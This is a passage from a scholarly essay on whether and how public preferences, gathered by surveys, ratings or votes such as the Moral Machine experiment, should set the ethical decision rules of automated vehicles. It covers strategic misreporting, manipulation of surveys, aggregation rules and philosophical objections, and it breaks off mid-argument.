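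Asking people for weights would create the same temptation. Suppose nine people want legality to have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth person wants 0.3. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.12. If the tenth person answers 1 instead, the average rises to 0.19, which is closer to what they want. The median would stay at 0.1 whatever the tenth person answered.

Hervé Moulin showed that if each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it, no one can gain by misreporting their favourite when the group uses the median. People's preferences over a single weight may fit this description, but a goal function needs several weights. If three people want weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median of each weight is 0.3, so the medians add up to only 0.9. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would make each weight depend on people's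 answers about the other attributes, which could bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this difficulty is general. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can accept every possible set of rankings, always pick a single winner, avoid having a dictator and ensure that nobody ever gains by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any kind of ballot, not just rankings, so collecting ratings instead doesn't avoid the difficulty.

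Majority judgment is therefore open to manipulation too. In the five-rater example, rater 1 considers c the most relevant attribute, but b has the highest median. If rater 1 lowers b from 3 to 1, b's median falls to 1 and c comes first. With means, a comes first, and a rater who prefers another attribute could at most raise that attribute to a tie with a. Someone who already rates an attribute above its median can't raise the median by rating it higher, but medians aren't harder to manipulate than means in every case.

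The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't predict how often people will misreport their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategic voter needs detailed information about other people's preferences, and under some rules the best false answer is computationally hard to find. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes, so a majority vote between two manoeuvres gives nobody a reason to lie. The choice experiment looks similar but lacks this protection, because the researchers use each answer to estimate weights for many other decisions. A participant who knew this and wanted cars to obey the law more strictly could choose the lawful action every time, even when they would actually accept a small offence.

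### Manipulating the survey itself

People other than the respondents could also influence the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as any action that changes a society's combined values in a way that suits the person taking it. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision is an opportunity for manipulation. Baum's examples include giving a say only to allies, asking loaded questions and drawing electoral districts to favour one side.

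Baum doesn't apply this account to vehicles, but the Utrecht studies show how much such decisions could matter. Everyone in the campus survey was under 35. If a legislature consulted only people that young, nobody over 80 would have a say in whether being over 80 should count against a victim. If the switch from drawings to animations caused the car's preservation to rank lower in ordinary driving, an insurer could make the public seem more worried about repair bills by choosing drawings. In the five-rater example, whoever chooses between means, medians and majority votes determines which option wins.

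None of these choices has to look suspicious. Baum observes that because several designs are ethically defensible, a designer can pick one for an indefensible reason, such as knowing what result it will give.

Manipulation can continue after the rules are fixed. Baum's examples range from disinformation to killing people who hold rival values, though the most extreme measures are most likely for very powerful AI systems. For cars, a manufacturer's advertising campaign before the next survey is a more realistic concern. But a road safety campaign could change the ratings too, and Baum's definition of manipulation deliberately includes benign influences such as ethics education. Someone therefore has to decide which influences are acceptable, and Baum argues that they can't base this decision on the public's combined values, because the decision helps determine those values.

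Baum suggests either judging manipulation by a separate ethical standard or designing a system that relies only partly on public values. In one version, the system would mainly maximise people's wellbeing and follow public values only where this didn't reduce wellbeing much. Under augmented utilitarianism, a moral authority, typically a legislature, instead appoints the people whose judgements count. That makes someone accountable for the choice, but it also lets a government choose people whose answers it expects to like. Publishing every individual rating would let outsiders recalculate the result with other rules, but it wouldn't show how people left out of the survey would have answered.

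## Voting on cases instead of rating attributes

Researchers can also show people whole cases, ask what the car should do, and base the car's decisions on their answers. The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw an automated car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. In one scenario, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A session contained 13 such dilemmas, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions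 by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. These people chose to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, the number of lives, gender, age, fitness, social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. The difference for age was 0.49, so people spared the younger characters in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People only weakly preferred sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers.

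Almost 493,000 participants also answered questions about themselves. Their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion affected how strong some preferences were, but none reversed a preference. Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters: a Western one that includes North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one of mostly Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

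### A system that votes

Awad and colleagues wanted to describe public opinion. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the same website's data to build a system that makes decisions. They intended it only for dilemmas that remain when the car has no technical way out and the law doesn't settle what it should do. The system works in four steps:

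1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They describe each outcome, x, by 23 numbers, such as how many of the victims are girls or male doctors and whether the victims were crossing legally.
2. For each voter i, the system estimates 23 coefficients, βᵢ. The voter's score for an outcome, βᵢ · x, is the sum of the 23 numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient.
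3. The system averages the coefficients of all the voters into one summary model, β̄.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the summary model to work out how a population of voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

In the second step, the probability that voter i prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 84 per cent. The third step is needed because a car about to crash has no time to evaluate 1.3 million separate models.

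On average, each voter made only about 14 comparisons, which is too few to determine 23 coefficients. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how scarce data affects accuracy, using 20 artificial voters whose true preferences they knew. With 20 features, the learned models picked the right winner from five options 74.6 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2 per cent of the time after 100. They expect much of the error to cancel out over a million voters, and cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' coefficients come from a common distribution.

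They could not run this test on the real data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have decided about a new dilemma. Instead they tested the third step by comparing the summary model's choice in 3,000 dilemmas with the result of a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little of what the individual models contain, but not that those models match the voters.

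Later evidence on that question is discouraging. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted similar models to 200 Moral Machine participants who had made unusually many comparisons, 69 on average. The models correctly predicted 60.1 per cent of choices they had not been fitted to, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding an interaction term for every pair of character types, to allow for combinations of features, lowered the accuracy to 58.1 per cent. The same kind of linear model correctly predicted 87.8 per cent of choices about kidney patients, so the poor result is probably due to the dilemmas and the small number of answers per person.

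### Why all the voting rules agree

Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the fourth step of their system doesn't require choosing between rules that have three properties. These rules treat all voters alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality), and moving an option up in people's rankings never harms its chances (monotonicity). Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. They showed that if the rankings come from one of two standard models, the option with the highest typical utility wins under every such rule, possibly tied with others. In this system, that is the option with the highest score β̄ · x.

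Both models treat a voter's utility for an option as a typical value plus random variation, which has the same spread for every option. If option a has a higher typical utility than option b, any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Suppose a neutral, monotonic rule accepted b and rejected a. If every voter swapped the two options, neutrality would require the rule to accept a and reject b. But the swap can only improve b's position overall and worsen a's, so monotonicity would require the rule to still accept b and reject a. A neutral, monotonic rule therefore cannot accept b without also accepting a.

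Under these models, the Borda count also becomes stable, in the sense that removing a losing option never changes the winner.

This doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that must handle any set of rankings people submit. The rankings in the fourth step come from a single averaged model, and averaging has already removed the disagreements that can produce majority cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three manoeuvres XYZ, a third YZX and a third ZXY, which produces a majority cycle. If everyone scores their first choice 10, their second 0 and their last −10, each manoeuvre averages 0. The summary model then generates all six possible rankings equally often, including three that nobody holds, so the manoeuvres tie and the cycle disappears.

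The difficult decision therefore comes in the third step, where the system averages different people's coefficients as if they were in the same units. The model assumes everyone's answers are equally random, so someone who answers consistently gets larger coefficients, and more influence on the average, than someone with the same priorities who wavers. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that several summary models might represent the voters more accurately than one, but they note that their theory would not cover a mixture of models.

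*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to more voting rules and more models. One option counts as better than another under the majority standard if at least as many voters prefer it, and under a second standard if at least as many voters rank it first, in the top two, and so on down the ranking. When voters can rank the options in any order, seven well-known rules can violate the majority standard. For example, suppose three voters rank five options abcde, edacb and bcdea. Two of the three prefer a to b, but Black's rule, which uses points when every option loses to some other option, selects b and not a. If the voters' utilities instead vary independently around typical values, following any of several common distributions, these rules all select the same options.

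Fioravanti and colleagues think this agreement helps justify the car's choice, because a designer can appeal to the good properties of every rule that supports it. But the rules agree because of the assumed model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the choice suits a population that doesn't fit the model. Fioravanti and colleagues leave strategic voting for later work.

### Who prevails when weights are averaged

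Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. In their model, everyone in the majority has one set of weights and everyone in the minority has another. Each set is an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, for example, they disagree about half of all cases, if every kind of trade-off is equally common. When everyone answers truthfully, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

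(angle between the average and the majority's weights) / (angle between the two groups' weights)

The formula gives these shares for minorities of three sizes:

| Cases on which the groups disagree | 10% minority | 30% minority | 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (30 degrees) | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 50% (90 degrees) | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 83% (150 degrees) | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups' views diverge. A minority of 30 per cent that disagrees with the majority about most cases wins only one dispute in eight.

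If both groups answer strategically, the minority does even worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own weights just enough to bring the average back to what it wants. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing its answer. With a minority of 30 per cent, an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree about more than roughly 86 per cent of cases.

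Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew neither, so the strategic result has little bearing on the existing data. It is a warning about a future system that lets people see the results and answer the questionnaire again.

Taking the median of each weight would stop an individual from gaining by lying. But with two uniform groups, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even if everyone told the truth. Feffer and colleagues also consider a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and uses their weights. A minority of 30 per cent would then get its way 30 per cent of the time, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But many economists dislike leaving so much to chance. Feffer and colleagues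 therefore recommend that people also discuss their disagreements, since a better formula alone won't reconcile them.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two people give harm a weight of 0.55 and legality 0.45, while a third gives harm 0.1 and legality 0.9. Manoeuvre A is better than B on harm by some amount and worse on legality by the same amount:

| | Harm | Legality | Preferred manoeuvre |
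|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Person 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Person 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |

A vote on this case would choose A by two to one, but the averaged weights choose B. The first two people prefer A when its advantage on harm is more than about 0.82 times its disadvantage on legality. The third person prefers A only when that ratio is above nine, and the averaged weights favor A only when it is above 1.5. Averaging therefore produces the third person's choice when the ratio is between about 0.82 and 1.5, and the majority's choice when it is between 1.5 and nine.

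This is compatible with the results of Feffer and colleagues, because a minority wins under averaging in the disputes where the majority is closest to indifference. The result could be called a fair compromise if the numbers are comparable between people, since the third person's margin is eight times as large as each of the others' and B does more to satisfy the group as a whole. If the numbers aren't comparable, one person has overruled two merely by reporting more lopsided weights.

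Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the Borda count is an ordinary majority vote, so the 98.2 per cent agreement means that the averaged model's choice differed from the estimated majority's in about one dilemma in fifty. The two would probably differ more often in a system limited to finely balanced cases.

### Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

A group can contradict itself even without weights or averages. Suppose Anna, Bram and a third person, Carla, agree that the car should mount the kerb if two things are true: this would greatly reduce the harm, and the offence would be excusable. They disagree about whether those things are true:

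| | Greatly reduces harm? | Offence excusable? | Mount the kerb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bram | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The car mounts the kerb if they vote on the reasons, but stays in its lane if they vote on the verdict. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this conflict a discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats people equally, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

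People judge reasons when they rate attributes for relevance, but they give verdicts on whole cases in the Moral Machine. The difference could matter if a legislature used the ratings to decide which attributes to keep. Suppose Anna would keep the car off the kerb only because driving there is illegal, Bram only because of the repair bill, and Carla only because a pedestrian there might be vulnerable. Each considers the other two objections irrelevant. Two of the three people then reject each objection, so the legislature drops all three attributes. The car mounts the kerb to avoid a slight injury in the lane, even though all three people would have kept it in its lane.

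Averaging their weights instead of dropping attributes would prevent this unanimous mistake, provided they score the manoeuvres the same way. It would not prevent every conflict between reasons and verdicts, as the example with weights of 0.55 and 0.1 shows.

Voting on verdicts has a different drawback. In the first example, a car that followed the majority's verdict would stay in its lane, but a court that asked why would find that a majority had rejected each possible ground for staying. The Utrecht and TNO researchers want a goal function partly so that a manufacturer can give reasons after a crash, so a vote on reasons is easier to defend for that purpose, even when most people dislike the result.

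The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. Nobody can collect a verdict on every traffic situation, so researchers have to infer weights from the cases people did judge, as both Noothigattu and colleagues and the Utrecht group do. Feffer and colleagues point out that participants in such a system in effect vote on the parameters of a ranking formula rather than on outcomes. The voters in Noothigattu's fourth step are simulated, and the earlier averaging has already determined the result.

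### Methods from 2026

Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a method that keeps the vote on verdicts by not averaging people's weights. It estimates each person's weights, predicts which of two options that person would choose in each case, and combines the predicted votes case by case. The votes could be combined by majority, which would choose manoeuvre A in the example with three sets of weights. They proved that nobody can gain by misreporting their weights under this method, because exaggeration doesn't add a second vote. The proof takes the reported weights as given, so it doesn't cover errors in estimating them. It also applies only to choices between two options, and with three manoeuvres the majority votes could form a cycle.

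A random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides each case, fits the same scheme. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare it would lose, measuring welfare by how much better the decisions suit people than a coin toss would. It lost 41.8 per cent of the highest achievable total on the Moral Machine data and 15.7 per cent on kidney allocation, where people mostly agreed about which features should count in a patient's favour. These totals add up different people's estimated utilities, so they too depend on interpersonal comparability.

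Another of their methods maximises total welfare but sets a floor for each person. With a floor of zero, the system cannot leave anyone worse off than a coin toss would. This has the same result as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Applying the method to driving would require good estimates of each person's preferences, which the Moral Machine data don't seem to provide. When the researchers split each participant's answers in half and estimated from each half how including one person affects another, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.08.

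Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead ask which options society should accept at all. They give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people approve of it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. To protect minorities, they give groups a veto that grows with their size. In the basic version, a fifth of the voters can block an option if all of them disapprove of it and rank it in their bottom fifth. Their preferred version also rejects any option that fewer than half the voters approve, and gives a group more power to block an option when it has fewer supporters.

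They tested these rules on 60 driving problems derived from the Moral Machine. In each problem, 137 simulated voters, with moral weights estimated from the website's dilemmas, judged 100 possible policies. The basic veto was not enough, since in all 60 problems it accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the voters approved. A simple majority threshold never accepted a policy that the basic veto would have blocked in the driving problems, but it did in 37 of 60 problems about kidney allocation. Every driving problem contained at least one policy that all voters approved. When the researchers combined their preferred veto with a rule that removes clearly inferior options, only the unanimously approved policies remained.

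This unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Dong and colleagues generated the approvals from each voter's estimated weights instead of asking people which policies they approved. It also contrasts with Wojtowicz and colleagues' finding that Moral Machine participants often disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against sparing someone. Even if every voter accepted several policies, someone would still have to choose one for the car, and Dong and colleagues leave that choice for later.

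## Whether public preferences should set a vehicle's ethics

Several critics would deny that an automated car should do what the public wants, even if a survey could establish exactly what that is, without any of the difficulties with ratings, weights and voting rules.

### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, start from two meanings of the word "values". It can refer to what people find desirable, which researchers can discover by observing them, or to ethical principles, which observation alone can't reveal. Applied to a car, their argument is:

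1. A survey establishes only what people prefer or believe.
2. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. Therefore, a survey alone can't establish what a car ought to do.

The naturalistic fallacy is the mistake of inferring an "ought" from an "is". Kim and colleagues give the example of concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

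A designer could make the argument valid by adding a premise, for example that machines ought to reflect the values people display. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They mention a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by copying pedestrians. It learned well because the pedestrians behaved well, but on a crowded New York street it might have become a "demon wheelchair". Designers could keep bad examples away from the machine, but then its norms would come from the designers' principles.

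Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in using the Moral Machine data to summarize what different cultures prefer. But a designer presumably wants the car to act rightly, and if a culture places less value on an ethnic minority, designing the car to follow that culture's preferences would build in the prejudice. The Moral Machine website didn't ask about ethnicity, but Kim and colleagues argue that leaving it out was an ethical choice, which made the data less accurate as a description of each culture and did nothing to justify the other preferences.

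Calling the car's score a "utility" doesn't solve the problem either. Classical utilitarians use the word for something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The totals in the Utrecht goal function are utilities in the choice-model sense, which measure only what people prefer, perhaps out of prejudice, so a car that maximises them isn't necessarily maximising anyone's welfare.

Kim and colleagues still want survey data. In their approach, ethical principles set conditions that an action must meet, and observation, including surveys, establishes whether it meets them. If a principle forbids cars to impose risks that people on the pavement haven't accepted, for example, a survey could help find out which risks they accept, but it couldn't justify the principle.

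Other critics are harsher. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote the philosopher John Harris, who calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that sampled preferences might decide who dies. Etienne considers the experiment's method and results unreliable. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he also argues that deploying machines that make such decisions would do society more harm than good. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to benchmarking algorithms with philosophical dilemmas, and calls applying trolley-style problems to vehicles perhaps the most common misuse of a thought experiment in AI.

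Defenders of surveys can answer the logical objection with the narrower premise that a car should follow people's combined opinions where they have no agreed moral truth to apply. Noothigattu and colleagues take roughly this position. They see the lack of formally stated, agreed principles as the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they propose using aggregated opinion instead, adding any agreed principles later. Because their system would act only after technical and legal options had run out, a law against discrimination would take precedence over a popular prejudice.

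This defence applies less to the Utrecht goal function, because the function also scores ordinary driving and treats legality as one attribute that others can outweigh.

### Whether moral errors cancel out

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, also doubt that a moral AI system has to dictate one true answer. Its designers could use the values of a particular group, combine models of many people's values by voting, or use only the values that everyone shares. More ambitiously, Conitzer and colleagues claim that the combined view may be morally better than any individual's, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out.

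Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority vote is likely to be right. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer. If each has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each person's chance is only 45 per cent. Combining opinions therefore makes matters worse if most people share the same prejudice. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, raises a similar doubt by comparing morality with physics, where a public vote would probably produce an inaccurate "folk physics".

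The claim that errors cancel also needs a standard for what counts as an error. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this standard can't be the crowd's own view, because the crowd would then be right by definition. The standard has to come from some other ethical view, but a main reason for consulting the crowd was to avoid choosing one. This objection is weaker against Noothigattu and colleagues' position, which needs only the premise that public opinion is a fair guide when nobody can agree on a standard.

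### A single choice and a policy

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that even a sensible answer to a single dilemma can make a bad rule. Once programmed, the answer applies to every car in every similar case, so "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Participants in the Moral Machine judged one crash at a time, and never the world that would result if all cars followed their answers. Jaques concludes that the question itself was wrong, so better sampling or more answers wouldn't help.

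Jaques argues that swerving away from a baby in a pushchair, even if the car then hits an elderly person, might seem right in one case, but as a general rule would make a supermarket car park too dangerous for old people to enter. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that protected only people who crossed legally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

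The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there usually move slowly enough to brake for everyone. But the argument about repetition is especially strong for a function that also controls ordinary driving. In the non-critical model from the Utrecht choice experiment, a manoeuvre that affects a child scores 0.32 less than one that affects someone over 80. On a narrow street with a child on one pavement and an 85-year-old on the other, every car with this function would pass closer to the 85-year-old, all else being equal. A single pass hardly matters, but over the years older people would bear more of the risk, and participants in the experiment were never asked whether they accepted that.

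Jaques would rather prevent such choices with guard rails, better crossings and clear sightlines. For the cases that remain, Jaques suggests a rule that involves chance, since it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers when luck has put people in danger. Respondents to the campus survey rated a lottery low in relevance. If Jaques is right, their answers are weak evidence against a lottery, because they too judged one scene at a time.

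Researchers could meet part of this objection by asking people about policies. They could describe how injuries would be distributed after a year of driving under each rule and ask which distribution people would accept. Relevance ratings are a step in this direction because they concern which considerations a car should use, rather than who should die in a particular crash.

### Who counts, and who decides that

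Some designers may want to use public opinion so that they don't have to take sides on ethical questions. Seth Baum argues that this is impossible:

1. Society has no single combined ethical view. It has many, depending on whose views count, how designers measure them and how they combine them.
2. These choices can lead a machine to behave very differently.
3. Designers have to make them before the process starts, so the process can't make them.
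4. Therefore, designers who defer to the public still make ethical choices themselves.

Baum calls the three choices standing, measurement and aggregation. Democracies face the problem of standing when they decide who may vote. In the United States, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Standing can matter even when no crash is imminent. Baum cites a study in which an automated vehicle's energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how it was programmed. Passengers benefit from a faster trip, while almost everyone else benefits from lower emissions. If a car learns its driving style from its passengers, the people who breathe the air outside and future generations have no say in how it drives.

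Measuring preferences requires deciding which of a person's views to record. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will also drive fast, but one that follows her view of how she should drive will save energy. Both methods are easy to build and either could be said to find her true view, so the designer has to choose. Aggregating different people's views is difficult partly because some people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is never acceptable, and another thinks the same of any limit on how people drive, no finite weights can represent them both accurately.

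The Utrecht studies are especially weak on standing. Nearly all the respondents were students or other young adults, although the questions concerned children, people over 80 and people with disabilities. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Children can't easily fill in a questionnaire about fair innings, so others would have to choose someone to speak for them.

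A representative sample would only partly solve this problem. Suppose five of its 100 respondents were over 80. If the other 95 rated fair innings 3.08 on average and all five rated it 1, the overall average would fall only to 2.98. The people who stand to lose most from the attribute would have almost no effect on its average rating. A legislature could give them more weight or consult them separately, but it would first have to decide that people at greater risk deserve a greater say.

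None of this shows that designers should replace surveys with a moral theory. Baum acknowledges that a designer who programs a car to maximise welfare must also decide whose welfare counts and whether to include future people. He thinks these decisions can matter more than the choice between public opinion and a theory. He allows that consulting the public at least reduces how much designers impose their own views, which gives some support to the idea that people should have a say in what affects them.

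### Three kinds of aggregation

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, develop the argument further. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) They distinguish three operations:

- Value aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an action, such as harm and legality, into an overall evaluation.
- Choice aggregation combines different people's rankings of the options into a group choice.
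- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the situations a machine might be in and the moral views that might be correct.

They define uncertainty aggregation with this formula:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here a is an action, c is a possible situation and v is a moral view, or way of valuing actions. Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the actual situation and v is the correct moral view, and the sum runs over all pairs of c and v.

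In the cyclist example, Anna's weights favour mounting the kerb and Bram's favour staying in the lane. Suppose the car assigns Anna's weights a probability of 0.8 and Bram's 0.2, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that a parked van hides a pedestrian on the pavement. If it does, mounting the kerb scores 0.1 for physical harm instead of 0.9.

| | Brake in lane | Mount the kerb, pavement empty | Mount the kerb, pedestrian hidden |
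|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's weights | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Bram's weights | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Combined, 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.588 | 0.622 | 0.174 |

If the pavement is certainly empty, the car mounts the kerb, because doing so scores 0.622 and braking in its lane scores 0.588. With the 10 per cent risk that the pavement is occupied, the score for mounting the kerb falls to 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.174 = 0.577, so the car brakes in its lane.

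The figure of 0.8 could mean either that the designers are 80 per cent confident that Anna's weights are morally correct or that 80 per cent of the public shares them. The calculation is the same, but a survey can supply only the public's share. To use that share as their level of confidence, the designers would have to assume that a view's popularity equals its probability of being true.

Baum and Slavkovik claim that combining people's views can't replace the weighing of moral considerations, and "merely relocates it". The Utrecht choice experiment supports this claim. Participants who had to choose between breaking the law and harming the environment weighed those attributes themselves. The researchers then reconstructed that weighing with an additive model and added their own rule that puts the less harmful group of actions first.

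But defenders of surveys want to move the weighing from engineers to the public. People who disagree about whether age should count may still agree that everyone should have one vote on it. Moving the weighing is a problem mainly if it hides important decisions or leaves them with the designers. The harm-group rule, which Gros and colleagues took from their ten-person pilot, is an example, but they state it openly, so critics can at least challenge it. Baum and Slavkovik themselves don't reject social aggregation. They want designers to state their assumptions, let others contest them, and revise them.

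Their own definitions show how easily a moral assumption can enter a formula. They require that adding a morally positive consideration always raise an action's overall value, and call this condition minimal and widely accepted. But a rule that judges an action by the worst harm it causes to anyone violates the condition, because a small benefit to someone else leaves the worst harm unchanged. A designer who adopted the condition as a technicality would therefore exclude a serious moral position before consulting anyone.

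Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's idea that some decisions belong to individuals, whatever the majority prefers. This idea suits a phone that filters images for its owner, but a car's choices endanger other people. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners who could program their own cars would protect people like themselves or, more likely, their own families. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that in shared systems, the right to block a decision might instead come from someone's professional role or a democratic mandate.

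### Prejudice, ignorance and reflection

Even a perfectly fair procedure can pass on bad opinions. Savulescu and colleagues set out this objection before answering it:

1. Policy should not follow prejudice or error, however common.
2. Surveys record prejudices and errors along with sound judgements.
3. The strength of a preference doesn't show which of these it is.
4. Therefore, a strong public preference isn't enough to justify a policy.

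In small studies with trolley dilemmas, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. Mood and wording can also affect answers. Awad and colleagues suggested treating the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. But Savulescu and colleagues note that in the Southern cluster of countries, the preference for people of high social status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. Selecting preferences by strength could therefore easily include the preference for high status.

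Savulescu and colleagues also reject the opposite view, that policymakers should ignore the public and follow moral theory. They warn that relying on theories alone could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Moral theories disagree with one another. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and could be diverted to kill one, a utilitarian would divert it and some deontologists would not. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin, so that all six people had an equal chance of survival. Theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases, and the way a case is worded can influence those intuitions too.

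Their alternative, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person using Rawls's method compares principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together. In the collective version, survey results are one input to a deliberation aimed at coherence between public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. A preference no longer counts if it turns out to come from bias, but it gains support if people in many cultures share it. Public attitudes should count for much more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

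In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) likewise propose a hybrid method, with kidney allocation as their test case. They are concerned about ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement.

Gros and colleagues collected explanations that show why such a filter would have to cover reasons as well as scores. Respondents to the campus survey gave social utility the lowest rating and psychological harm the second-highest in critical scenarios. Their explanations for the psychological harm rating seemed to rest mainly on family status. One wrote that a man with a family would "provoke more psychological damage to a higher number of people". A car that followed this reasoning would sacrifice a single man to spare a father. Anyone reading only the averages would conclude that the public had rejected ranking people by social position, but concern about grief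 would bring back part of that ranking.

Fair innings is a harder case for collective reflective equilibrium, because the method would rely most heavily on public opinion where that opinion seems least settled. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) reports Harris's view that people who equally want to go on living have lives of equal value and deserve equal treatment. The fair innings principle implies that someone who has had a full life has a weaker claim. Reasonable people hold both views, so under the method the survey should get more weight. But the ratings for fair innings were widely scattered, and studies of repeated answers suggest that people change their answers most on closely balanced questions.

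Reflection doesn't guarantee improvement either. Seth Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Few people would consider a machine safer if it adopted that conclusion. Group discussion has other problems, such as groupthink. Collective reflective equilibrium offers some protection against extreme conclusions, because a principle that conflicts with judgements held almost everywhere would lose support. But someone must still decide whether a judgement is a prejudice or evidence against a theory.

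### Rules for people who disagree

Some philosophers think the search for the public's moral view starts from the wrong question. Robinson quotes Johannes Himmelreich, who wrote in 2018 that automated vehicles "pose primarily a political problem, not a moral one". Iason Gabriel similarly asked in 2020 whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree about values. Their position suggests the following argument:

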